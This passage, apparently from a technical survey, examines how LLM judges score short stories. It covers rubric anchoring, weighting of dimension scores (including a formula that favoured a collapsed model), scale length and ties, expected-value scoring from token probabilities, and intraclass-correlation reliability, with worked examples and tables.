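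The anchored rubric also didn't stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from disagreeing with the other judges. With this rubric, Gemini gave stories by Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, an average of −44.4, while GPT-5.4 gave them 34.9. With the bare names, Gemini's average was 22.1 and GPT-5.4's was 37.7. A larger gap is expected because Story Quality has a much longer scale, but the gap is also larger relative to the spread of scores. It is almost half the distance between the best and worst sources under the anchored rubric, compared with a little over a quarter under the bare one.

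A rough recalculation from the ten published averages gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.9 for both rubrics. The published figures are lower, which suggests that they describe individual stories. If so, the anchored rubric made almost no difference to how well the judges agreed about the ten sources, but it helped with scoring single stories. That would be useful for training, which relies on single scores, but it needs a direct test.

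Other benchmarks offer some indirect support for detailed instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also scored 14 models on WritingBench, which describes the score levels for each criterion. For each model, the two judges' average scores were within about half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

### A description for every mark

Story Quality leaves the judge to choose a number within each band. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, instead described every whole number from 1 to 10. They were testing whether knowledge about a country's customs helped small models write five-sentence stories set there. For coherence, a 10 is completely logical, a 9 has one minor issue, an 8 has some small inconsistencies, a 7 has a few unclear transitions or minor plot inconsistencies, and a 6 has multiple small flaws. Neighbouring descriptions differ mostly in words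 such as "some", "few" and "multiple", and a five-sentence story has little room for such distinctions.

Two people and GPT-4o scored the stories using the same description for each mark, but their scores still fell in different parts of the scale. For English stories set in Indonesia, the people's coherence scores averaged about 8.0 and GPT-4o's about 5.2. On the scale, the people's average corresponds to a mostly coherent story with small inconsistencies, and GPT-4o's to a story with noticeable inconsistencies.

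It also did not make them agree on which stories were better. GPT-4o's coherence scores for the English stories had a correlation close to zero with the people's scores for all three countries tested (China, Indonesia and Egypt). For stories in the local languages, the correlation was between 0.7 and 0.9. The two people also agreed better with each other in the local languages, except on the stories set in China, where they agreed fairly well in English too.

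Tonga and colleagues suggest that readers differ more over style in English. The spread of quality may also matter. Average coherence marks ranged only from 8.4 to 9.5 across different sets of English stories about Egypt, but from 1.7 to 6.1 for the Arabic stories. Whatever the rubric, raters can easily agree that a nearly unreadable story is worse than a decent one. They will find it harder to agree on how to rank several decent stories, and a policy that already writes competently will produce groups of decent stories.

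### Criteria written for one prompt

A fixed rubric uses the same dimensions for a ghost story and a wedding speech. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues instead had Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, write five new criteria for each of 1,000 writing tasks. Each criterion has a name, an explanation and a description of the score levels. People checked that the criteria were reasonable. A judge then scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion, gives its reasons and averages the five scores.

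For a prompt about a lighthouse keeper who can't swim, one criterion might be whether her inability to swim affects the outcome. A fixed rubric can cover this only under a general heading such as fulfilling the prompt. Wu and colleagues report 84% agreement with human judgements for criteria written for each prompt, compared with 67% and 58% for two sets of fixed criteria. But only 183 of the 1,000 tasks are in literature and art, and the rest include legal, financial and academic writing. The advantage may be smaller for fiction alone, because short stories have more in common with each other than a contract has with an advertisement, and fixed criteria may therefore suit them better.

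Criteria written for one prompt make it harder to compare scores across prompts. One story may get a 7 for its suspense and another for its period detail, so an average over many prompts doesn't show which qualities a model lacks. This matters less for training with GRPO, which compares stories written for the same prompt, as long as every story in the group is scored on the same criteria. But if the five criteria leave out something important, such as the quality of the dialogue, training on that prompt doesn't reward the policy for improving it.

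The method also depends heavily on the model that writes the criteria. To reduce costs, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller judge on about 155,000 scores from Claude 3.7, which had also written the criteria. Two versions of Claude 3.7 took the top two places in the published results. Those rankings may be deserved, but a judge trained on Claude's scores and using Claude's criteria could easily favour Claude's way of writing.

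Another approach is to build the same kind of requirement into every prompt. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page describes a benchmark in which each story must include ten assigned elements and a panel of judges marks it from 0 to 10. The judges can then check something specific to each story without new criteria. After August 2025 the benchmark replaced these scores with pairwise comparisons.

### Combining the dimension scores

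The simplest way to combine the dimension scores is to average them. This treats every dimension as equally important, which is a choice about what makes a good story even if nobody intended it. Letting the judge give its own overall score avoids a fixed formula, but Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HoWToBench* that judges combine the dimensions inconsistently, sometimes averaging them and sometimes stressing one, even for the same task.

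In one method, a language model sets the weights for each writing task from the instructions alone, and a formula uses them to combine the scores. Suppose a story gets 9 for logic and 5 for richness of detail. Equal weights give it 7. Weights of 0.8 for logic and 0.2 for detail, which might suit a detective puzzle, give it 8.2. The reverse, which might suit a travel sketch, gives it 5.8. Because the weights depend only on the task, all stories written for the same prompt are scored with the same weights. The method ranked ten models much as human readers did, with a correlation of 0.93, but the test used Chinese texts that included speeches and reports as well as fiction.

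Researchers can also derive the weights from the scores themselves. In *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026) had a judge rate 4,000 popular Chinese web novels from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions. They put the dimensions on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across the novels. The weights ranged from 0.115 for the balance between characters to 0.138 for consistent characterisation. Equal weights would each be 0.125, so the result is close to an ordinary average. According to Lin and colleagues, the main practical advantage of the derived weights is that fewer novels have identical totals.

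This method measures which dimensions vary together, which may have little to do with what readers value. A single weighted sum accounted for 75.6% of the variation in the scores. Lin and colleagues interpret it as overall narrative quality, but a halo effect in the judge would produce the same pattern. The method also gives less weight to a dimension whose scores don't vary with the rest, even if that is because the judge is detecting something important that the other dimensions don't cover.

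### How a formula rewarded a collapsed model

The original formula for EQ-Bench Longform shows how much harm an aggregation rule can do. For each of the six faults among its twelve dimensions, the formula subtracts the score from 20, so that a story without the fault gets 20 points. One fault, "Forced Poetry or Metaphor", gets special treatment. If r is its score, the formula uses

20 × ((20 − r) / 20)^1.7

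and counts the result five times, while every other dimension counts once. Raising a fraction to the power of 1.7 makes it smaller, and it shrinks low fractions most. A story therefore gets very little credit here unless it is nearly free of forced metaphors.

Rajendhran and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen3.5-9B and to a version they had trained to imitate human stories directly, without a judge. The trained version wrote far too much and averaged −60.6 on Story Quality, compared with 18.5 for the base model. The table shows both totals, recalculated from the published averages for each dimension.

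| | Collapsed model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Six merits, added together | 15.3 | 61.1 |
| Five other faults, each subtracted from 20, then added | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| Forced poetry: score for the fault | 1.4 | 17.4 |
| Subtracted from 20 | 18.6 | 2.6 |
| After the power of 1.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 |
| Counted five times | 88.4 | 3.1 |
| **Original formula, out of 100** | **41.2** | **32.0** |
| **Equal weights and no power, out of 100** | **25.9** | **42.5** |

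The original total for the collapsed model is the sum of 15.3, 28.2 and 88.4, divided by 16 (eleven dimensions counted once and one counted five times) and multiplied by 5 to convert a mark out of 20 to one out of 100, which gives 41.2. With equal weights, it is the sum of 15.3, 28.2 and 18.6, divided by 12 and multiplied by 5, which gives 25.9. The published totals are 41.9 and 32.2 for the original formula and 26.0 and 42.6 for equal weights. The small differences probably come from rounding and from applying the power to each story before averaging.

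The judge had scored the collapsed model's stories sensibly. It gave them about 1 out of 20 for plot and between 2 and 4 for each of the other merits, and it found almost no forced metaphors because the writing had almost no metaphors. The mistake was in the formula, which awarded points for the absence of this fault. The forced-poetry score contributed about 28 of the collapsed model's 41 points, compared with 1 of the base model's 32.

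The collapsed model outscored the base model mainly because of the weight of five. With the power of 1.7 but a weight of one, the base model leads by about 42 to 25. With a weight of five and no power, the collapsed model leads by about 43 to 35. If the power is kept, the collapsed model overtakes the base model once the weight passes about 3.3.

Subtracting the fault scores from 20 does not by itself change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every story's total. It does make the totals misleading. A text with no merits and no faults would get 62.5 out of 100 under the original EQ-Bench formula, 50 under equal weights and 0 on Story Quality. Even on Story Quality, that text would beat any story that loses more points than it earns, so a writer can sometimes score higher by attempting less. But no single fault dominates the Story Quality total. Overwrought language accounts for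 20 of the 251 points on its sixteen dimensions, or 8%, while forced poetry has 31% of the weight in the original EQ-Bench formula.

The heavy weight on forced metaphors may have had a sensible purpose. When EQ-Bench added weights to a separate creative-writing benchmark in 2024, the stated reason was to increase "discriminative power", because scores were bunching at the top. Forced metaphors do separate capable models. On the published averages, they account for nearly half of GPT-5.4's lead over the model that Rajendhran and colleagues trained with their judge. But a formula tuned to separate capable models can still fail on one that has stopped writing proper stories, as sometimes happens in training.

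Rajendhran and colleagues switched to equal weights for their own results. Across 18 models, this raised the correlation between EQ-Bench Longform and Story Quality from 0.72 to 0.93. The rank correlation rose much less, from 0.91 to 0.95, so most models kept roughly the same place. The benchmark now agrees better with the researchers' own rubric, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with readers would be. Equal weights also widened their trained model's lead over its base model from 13.5 points to 17.2. They published the scores for each dimension so that anyone can apply either weighting.

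The original formula would be much more dangerous as a training reward. The base model would gain about 27 points by cutting its forced metaphors to the collapsed model's level and changing nothing else, but only about 13 by raising all six merits to GPT-5.4's level. Plain prose is also far easier to learn than better plots and characters, so a policy trained on this formula would probably learn it first.

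## The integer scale: how many points to use and what ties cost

Every formula in the previous section adds or averages whole-number marks, which assumes that each step on the scale is worth the same amount. That is true of an interval scale, such as temperature, where the step from 10 to 15 degrees equals the step from 20 to 25. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, where the gap between first and second place may be a second or an hour. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a paper on how to check automatic evaluators against people, classes ratings of quality as ordinal. The judge rates a story with an 8 above one with a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may be larger or smaller than the step from 5 to 6.

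Averaging scores can rank models in the wrong order when the steps between scores are not equally valuable to readers. Suppose model A writes two stories that score 5 and 9, and model B writes two that score 6 and 7. Model A has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. But suppose readers abandon most stories that score 5 and finish most that score 6, and that a story's value to them, out of 100, is 20 for a 5, 60 for a 6, 70 for a 7 and 85 for a 9. Model B's stories are then worth more to readers on average, 65 to 52.5.

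*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes this objection to averaged ratings. It cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as interval data and only one gave a reason. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), however, averages its ratings and cites statisticians who defend the practice, one of whom says researchers can do so "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion".

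Researchers can check whether the spacing matters by comparing, for each mark, the share of each model's stories that earned at least that mark. If one model's share is never smaller and is sometimes larger, its average is higher however the marks are spaced. In the example, model B has more stories at 6 or above and model A has more at 8 or above, so which model has the higher average depends on the spacing.

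### A ten-point scale with two marks in use

Suppose a set of stories ranges in true quality from 1 to 10, and a judge scales this range evenly to fit between 7 and 8, then rounds to the nearest integer. Stories below 5.5 get a 7 and those above get an 8. Stories worth 1 and 5 therefore tie, as do stories worth 6 and 10, but stories worth 5 and 6 get different marks. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) derives the general rule that the narrower the range a judge uses, the further apart in quality two texts must be before their marks are sure to differ.

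The chance that two stories tie is the sum, over all marks, of the squared share of stories given that mark. If a judge gives 7 to 20% of stories and 8 to 80%, the chance is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Dividing 1 by this chance gives the number of equally used marks that would produce ties just as often, here about 1.5. The table also shows how often the highest mark in a group of five stories goes to more than one of them, assuming the marks are independent.

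| How the judge uses the scale | Chance that two stories tie | Equivalent number of equally used marks | Chance of a tie for first among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten marks equally often | 10% | 10 | 23% |
| 7 and 8 equally often | 50% | 2 | 84% |
| 7 for 20% of stories, 8 for 80% | 68% | 1.5 | 99% |

Real judges often come close to this. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models score two chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred answers nearly always got high marks, often above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone.

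Bunching varies a lot between judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their marks for mathematical solutions across the scale, while two Qwen3 models put most of theirs near 10. Judges can also bunch towards the middle. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of this gap may come from errors in the human marks, because the top fifth will include essays that the human markers overrated. Plotting a judge's marks before using them shows which parts of the scale it uses.

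### Whether a longer scale helps

A scale with more points seems the obvious way to reduce ties. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. The ranges below cover the three judges. The last row shows how often the top-scoring answer was also one of GPT-4's favourites, with ties broken at random. Choosing an answer at random would match a favourite 36% of the time.

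| | Accept or reject | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random answers tie | 50–58% | 24–30% | 10–14% |
| Equivalent number of equally used marks | 1.7–2.0 | 3.3–4.2 | 7.0–9.9 |
| Prompts with a tie for first | 77–78% | 60–66% | 40–47% |
| Top answer was a GPT-4 favourite | 48–51% | 48–58% | 54–62% |

The 100-point scale did better, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of its 101 possible marks, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the marks they gave were multiples of five. In effect, it worked like a scale of seven to ten points. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the answers one judge had picked, they detected no difference between the formats, although their test could have missed a small one.

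Landesberg found many more ties, in 67% of pairs. The judge, GPT-5, gave only about 20 different marks on a scale of 0 to 100. The two answers in each pair were to the same prompt, as in training, and such answers tend to be closer in quality than two picked at random from thousands.

A longer scale can also replace ties with mistakes. Girrbach and colleagues published figures for both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale, and averaging them over the twelve judges gives the following:

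| | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as GPT-4's preference | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Opposite order | 13% | 21% |
| Accuracy if a coin toss breaks ties | 60% | 61% |

Extra points on the scale help only if the judge can tell the stories apart. The ten-point scale removed about a third of the ties, but the judges' new preferences were right only slightly more often than wrong. Some judges did better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 71% to 75% on the last measure, while InternLM2.5-20B stayed at 51%.

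Some statistics hide the problems ties cause. If the correct order of three stories is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C, it orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. Tau-a, the simplest version of Kendall's tau, divides by all three pairs and gives 0.67. The more common tau-b adjusts for the tie and gives 0.82, but anyone using this judge to pick the best story would still have to choose between A and B at random. Gondara and colleagues found that the accept-or-reject format had the highest tau-b for two of their three judges, although it left the most ties at the top. For choosing among stories, tau-a or the share of correct first choices is a better measure than tau-b.

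### Which range agrees best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale affects how well judges agree with human raters. They drew 25 items from each of six benchmarks, 150 in all. Twelve graduate students scored every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order. Six models did the same: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers compared each item's average human score with its average model score, using an intraclass correlation that falls if one group scores more harshly than the other.

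| Benchmark | What the raters judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Summaries | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
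| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended questions | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

Model marks agreed best with human marks on the 0–5 scale overall and worst on 0–10, but the differences were small. The average gap between the human and model marks was 11.1% of the scale's length on 0–5, 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100. The overall result was reversed on MT-Bench, one of the two benchmarks closest to judging creative work, where 0–10 did best. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so a few unusual ones could change the order. The best scale also varied by judge. GPT-4o agreed with people best on 0–5 (0.816, against 0.760 on 0–10 and 0.810 on 0–100), Mistral did best on 0–100, and Llama did equally well on 0–5 and 0–100.

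Changing the scale also changed which items a judge marked highly. Li and colleagues took the marks each judge gave on different scales, converted them to a common range, and measured how well they agreed. Agreement averaged 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, so the choice of scale had more influence where quality was a matter of opinion.

The study can't settle how many whole-number points a story judge's scale should have. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.6 for an answer between 3 and 4, so the results concern the range named in the instructions and not the effect of rounding to whole numbers, which creates many ties. None of the benchmarks consisted of fiction. The study also measured whether people and models gave the same scores, whereas Gondara and colleagues measured whether judges picked the same best answer. A judge that scores every story two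 points lower than people do disagrees with their scores but ranks the stories in the same order, so 0–5 can do better on one measure and 0–100 on the other.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of scale affected marks more than rankings. They had GPT-5-mini mark the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the marks to a common range of 0 to 100. On WritingBench, the average was 89.9 with a 0–5 scale, 84.5 with 0–10 and 85.9 with 0–100. Two papers testing the same model could therefore differ by five points because of the scale alone. But when they compared eight models on two other benchmarks, the ranking was the same on all six scales they tried.

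Results on their more unusual scales suggest that judges favour familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common mark was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave the maximum to 78.9% of answers, though many of these were solutions to mathematical or scientific problems and may have deserved it.

Telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum mark made its marks more consistent across scales. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, many answers had converted marks more than 10 points away from their 0–5 marks. The instruction cut the share of such answers from 65% to 3% for mathematical answers, but only from 97% to 72% on a benchmark of open-ended requests. Perfection is harder to recognise in an open-ended answer, so a story rubric would need to describe more fully what earns the top mark.

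### Reading the judge's probabilities

A judge's mark leaves out some of what the model has computed. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the judge writes its mark, these probabilities show how close it came to giving a different mark.

The judge usually prints either its most likely mark or one drawn at random according to the marks' probabilities. The score can instead be the expected value, which is the sum of each mark times its probability. The two stories below tie if the judge prints the most likely mark.

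| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest mark | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Story B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | 6.7 |

For story A, the expected value is 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.05 = 7.3. The judge gave an 8 more probability than a 6 for story A, and the reverse for story B, and the expected value keeps this difference. Averaging the marks also treats the scale as an interval scale.

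If some of the probability falls on tokens that aren't marks, the probabilities of the marks have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Otherwise a judge that puts 90% on a 7 and 10% on an unrelated word would produce a score of 6.3.

A judge that explains itself may write other digits before its score, as in "Step 2", so the score must be located before its probabilities can be read. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests judges that read both images and text, a program looks for the label "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. If the label is missing, the program looks for a digit near the words "score" or "rating", and failing that, it takes the last such digit in the reply. The program found the right digit in all 300 replies that the researchers checked by hand. One service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers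 gave any missing score a probability of 0.00001.

When a mark takes up more than one token, the probability of its first token also covers every other mark that starts with that token. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of 3.8, which a model may write as "3", "." and "8". The paper instead uses whole numbers that fit in one token and gets the decimals from the expected value. On a ten-point scale, some models write 10 as "1" and "0", so the highest mark can be mistaken for the lowest. A scale of 1 to 9 or 0 to 9 avoids this.

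### How much the expected value improves scores

Girrbach and colleagues compared expected values with printed marks on a ten-point scale, breaking ties at random. The table shows how often each method ordered pairs of answers correctly, averaged over ten benchmarks, and how well its scores matched GPT-5-mini's ranking of answers from 22 models to the same prompt.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order: printed mark | Pairs in the right order: expected value | Rank correlation: printed mark | Rank correlation: expected value |
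|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Three judges improved and one, Qwen3, became much worse. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this decline to poorly calibrated probabilities. The problem with writing 10 may also have contributed, since Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A fifth judge, Prometheus, was trained specifically to evaluate text but failed completely because it did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number. It is therefore worth testing the method on a few stories with an obvious quality ranking before relying on it.

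For the three judges that improved, expected values correlated with individual human or GPT-4 ratings about as well as printed marks did (average correlations of 0.59 to 0.64 for both). Expected values helped mainly in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined expected values with a 100-point scale. They counted conflicts between direct scoring and pairwise comparison, such as when the lower-scored answer wins the comparison, or when the judge prefers one of two answers with equal scores. The table shows the percentage of pairs with a conflict.

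| Judge | Printed mark, 5-point scale | Expected value only | 100-point scale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 17.1 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 25.5 | 24.0 | 22.6 |

Each change helped on its own, and using both helped most. But a tie counts as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, so some of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. Breaking ties at random would resolve about half of those conflicts. The gain in accuracy was smaller. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the new score was closer than the printed mark to a human-checked reference in 52% of cases on the five-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale, where 50% would mean no advantage.

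Wang and colleagues also trained models on answers that the judge had scored. For a small Llama model, the share of test answers that beat a standard competitor's rose from 20.9% with five-point marks to 24.2% with 100-point expected values. They changed the scale and the scoring method together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

### When probabilities are not available

Many services don't reveal a model's probabilities. Even when they do, the probabilities may contain little information if the judge reasons before scoring. A judge that has just written "so this story deserves a 7" will put nearly all its probability on 7, although it might have reached an 8 on another run.

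The simplest remedy is to run the judge several times and average its marks. This works only if the settings allow some randomness, since otherwise the judge will usually give the same mark each time. Girrbach and colleagues asked each judge for ten marks per answer. Even for the steadiest judges, at least one mark in five differed from the judge's most frequent mark for that answer, and for the least steady, more than half did.

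With one random mark each, story A above would score higher than story B 52% of the time, tie 36% of the time and score lower 12% of the time. With ten marks each, A's average would be higher about 96% of the time. Averaging ten marks takes ten times as much reading and reduces only random error, so it would not correct for a judge that consistently overrates ornate prose.

Pairwise comparison can settle the remaining ties. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Direct scoring had tied 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. Comparison chose a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. A researcher could reduce the reading by scoring every story directly and comparing only those that tie for first. Landesberg also asked the judge to state the probability that one answer was better. These stated probabilities differed from its actual success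 rate by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities.

Scoring several dimensions also reduces ties. If a judge uses only 7 and 8, one dimension allows two scores, but the total of six dimensions can take seven values, from 42 to 48. If the judge gives each mark half the time and scores each dimension independently, the chance that two stories tie falls from 50% to 23%. A strong halo effect would remove this advantage, because a judge that gives a story the same mark on every dimension can produce only two totals, 42 and 48. *SAJA* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting a judge's scores to match human ones, found that ordinary rubric marks correlated with human judgement about as well as full probabilities did (0.36 and 0.37).

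## Reliability: repeated runs, different judges and different prompts

Researchers usually measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between stories. The statistic has several versions, and its value depends heavily on which stories are in the test, so ICCs of 0.9 from two studies may not be comparable.

### Calculating the intraclass correlation

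Suppose three judges give four stories these marks out of 10:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Story B | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Story C | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Story D | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

In their study of grading scales, Li, Zhao and colleagues treat each mark as the sum of the overall average, an adjustment for the story, an adjustment for the judge and a remainder. Story A averages 3 points below the overall average of 6 and judge 1 averages 1 point above it, so the expected mark is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Judge 1 gave story A a 5, leaving a remainder of 1. Only four of the twelve marks have a nonzero remainder, and each is either 1 or −1.

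The calculation starts with a mean square for each part, which measures how widely that part varies:

- Stories: 3 × (3² + 1² + 1² + 3²) / 3 = 20
- Judges: 4 × (1² + 1² + 2²) / 2 = 12
- Remainders: (1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 6 = 0.67

The brackets hold the squared distances from what would be expected if that part had no effect. The multiplier is the number of marks behind each average, and the divisor is the number of distances that can vary freely (one fewer than the number of stories or judges, and 3 × 2 for the remainders). Remainders alone would make the averages differ a little, so the next step subtracts them. The variance between stories is (20 − 0.67) / 3 = 6.44, and between judges it is (12 − 0.67) / 4 = 2.83. The ICC is then

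6.44 / (6.44 + 2.83 + 0.67) = 0.65

Most of the shortfall comes from judge 3, whose scores are 3 points lower than the others' but put the stories in a very similar order. If only the differences between stories matter, the judge variance can be left out, which gives 6.44 / (6.44 + 0.67) = 0.91. The lower figure measures absolute agreement and the higher one consistency. All three judges would pick story D as the best. But if a magazine accepted every story that scored 7 or more, it would accept two stories using judge 1, three using judge 2 and one using judge 3. In GRPO, a judge that is equally harsh to every story in a group gives the same training signal as a lenient one.

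A judge can rank stories in the same order as the other judges but lower both versions of the ICC by spreading its scores further apart, so consistency isn't quite the same as agreement in ranking.

Averaging the three judges' scores divides the judge and remainder variances by three, which raises the absolute ICC from 0.65 to 0.85. Papers often publish only the ICC for the average. In the human evaluation by Rajendhran and colleagues, the average of two annotators' overall scores had an ICC of 0.538. The weighted kappa, which measures two raters' agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.364. The gap between these numbers is misleading, because an ICC of 0.538 for the average of two raters corresponds to about 0.37 for one rater.

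### Running the same judge again

Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the same stories three times. The table gives the ICC for the consistency of a single run. The share of pairs in the same order is calculated from the published Kendall's tau, ignoring ties. The spread is the standard deviation of each story's three scores, averaged over the stories.

| Rubric | Stories | ICC | Pairs in the same order in two runs | Spread |
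|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Quality | 20 | 0.973 | 93% | 8.3 points |
| EQ-Bench Longform | 20 | 0.987 | 95% | 2.1 points |
| EQ-Bench Creative | 9 | 0.975 | 94% | 2.2 points |

The 20 stories form 190 pairs, so on Story Quality about 13 pairs changed order from one run to the next. The spread of 8.3 points comes from an older version of the rubric, whose scale ran from −180 to 105. The researchers chose stories from the whole range of quality, including some that scored below zero and some above 70, which makes a high ICC much easier to get. The test used GPT-5.4, which scored their final results, but Gemini 3 Flash supplied the training reward, so the test doesn't show how steady the reward was.

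Small judges from 2023 also look steady when their scores are averaged over three runs, but single runs are less reliable. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had two such judges score the HANNA stories three times on each dimension, and called the models "remarkably self-consistent". For the three-run averages, Beluga-13B's ICCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 and Mistral-7B's from 0.63 to 0.90, with surprise lowest and coherence highest for both. For a single run, Mistral-7B's ICC for surprise falls from 0.63 to about 0.36, and Beluga-13B's for coherence falls from 0.93 to about 0.82.

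Beluga-13B's scores were less consistent when the prompt included HANNA's description of each mark. The ICC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for engagement and from 0.79 to 0.70 for surprise. GPT-5.4 was also slightly less consistent with the long Story Quality rubric than with EQ-Bench Longform's bare list of criterion names. A detailed rubric may make the judge decide more small, borderline questions. It can still help different judges agree, as the older Story Quality rubric seems to have done.

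Some researchers instead count how often a judge repeats its exact score. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small judges score each answer three times from 0 to 100 and reports the percentage of answers that got the same score every time. By this measure, scores of 71, 71 and 72 fail just as much as 20, 60 and 90. But adding a few terrible stories to the test doesn't automatically improve the result.

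### Changing the judge

The table gives more results from Rajendhran and colleagues' comparison of three judges. It shows average scores on the older Story Quality rubric for seven of the ten sources. Two of the judges also appear as writers.

| Stories by | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 80.5 | 75.8 |
| People | 83.3 | 78.7 | 70.3 |
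| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0 | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 74.9 | 70.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.4 | 39.1 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | −114.9 | −84.2 | −66.9 |
| **Best minus worst** | **208** | **165** | **143** |

The judges ranked all ten sources almost identically. The only reversal was that GPT-5.4 put GPT-5.4-mini just above Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Pro uses a wider range of scores, rating the best source 18 points higher than GPT-5.4 does and the worst 48 points lower. This hardly matters for ranking the sources, but it would matter a great deal to someone who used a fixed cut-off, say 20 points, to decide which models' stories to keep.

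All three judges come from Google or OpenAI and might be biased toward the same kinds of prose, so the researchers repeated two evaluations on five writing models, changing only the judge, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On LongBench-Write, a benchmark of long texts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave every model a quality score 15 to 21 points (out of 100) lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that Gemma 4 31B dropped just below the model the researchers had trained.

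The other evaluation used Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The researchers report the same order under both judges, but in their published ratings two models swap places. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B were almost equal, at 969 and 966, while with Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen led by 963 to 937. The rest of the order was the same, but the five models differed greatly in strength, which made them easy to rank.

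Judges can agree much less about single pieces than about how models rank. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) had three judges rate 1,023 pieces of work, such as analogies, on subjective qualities like usefulness. The average of their ratings had an ICC between 0.48 and 0.67, depending on the quality, which corresponds to only about 0.24 to 0.40 for one judge. Yet the ranking of 21 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.945) when the researchers kept only the items on which all three judges agreed, because averaging over many items hid most of the disagreement.

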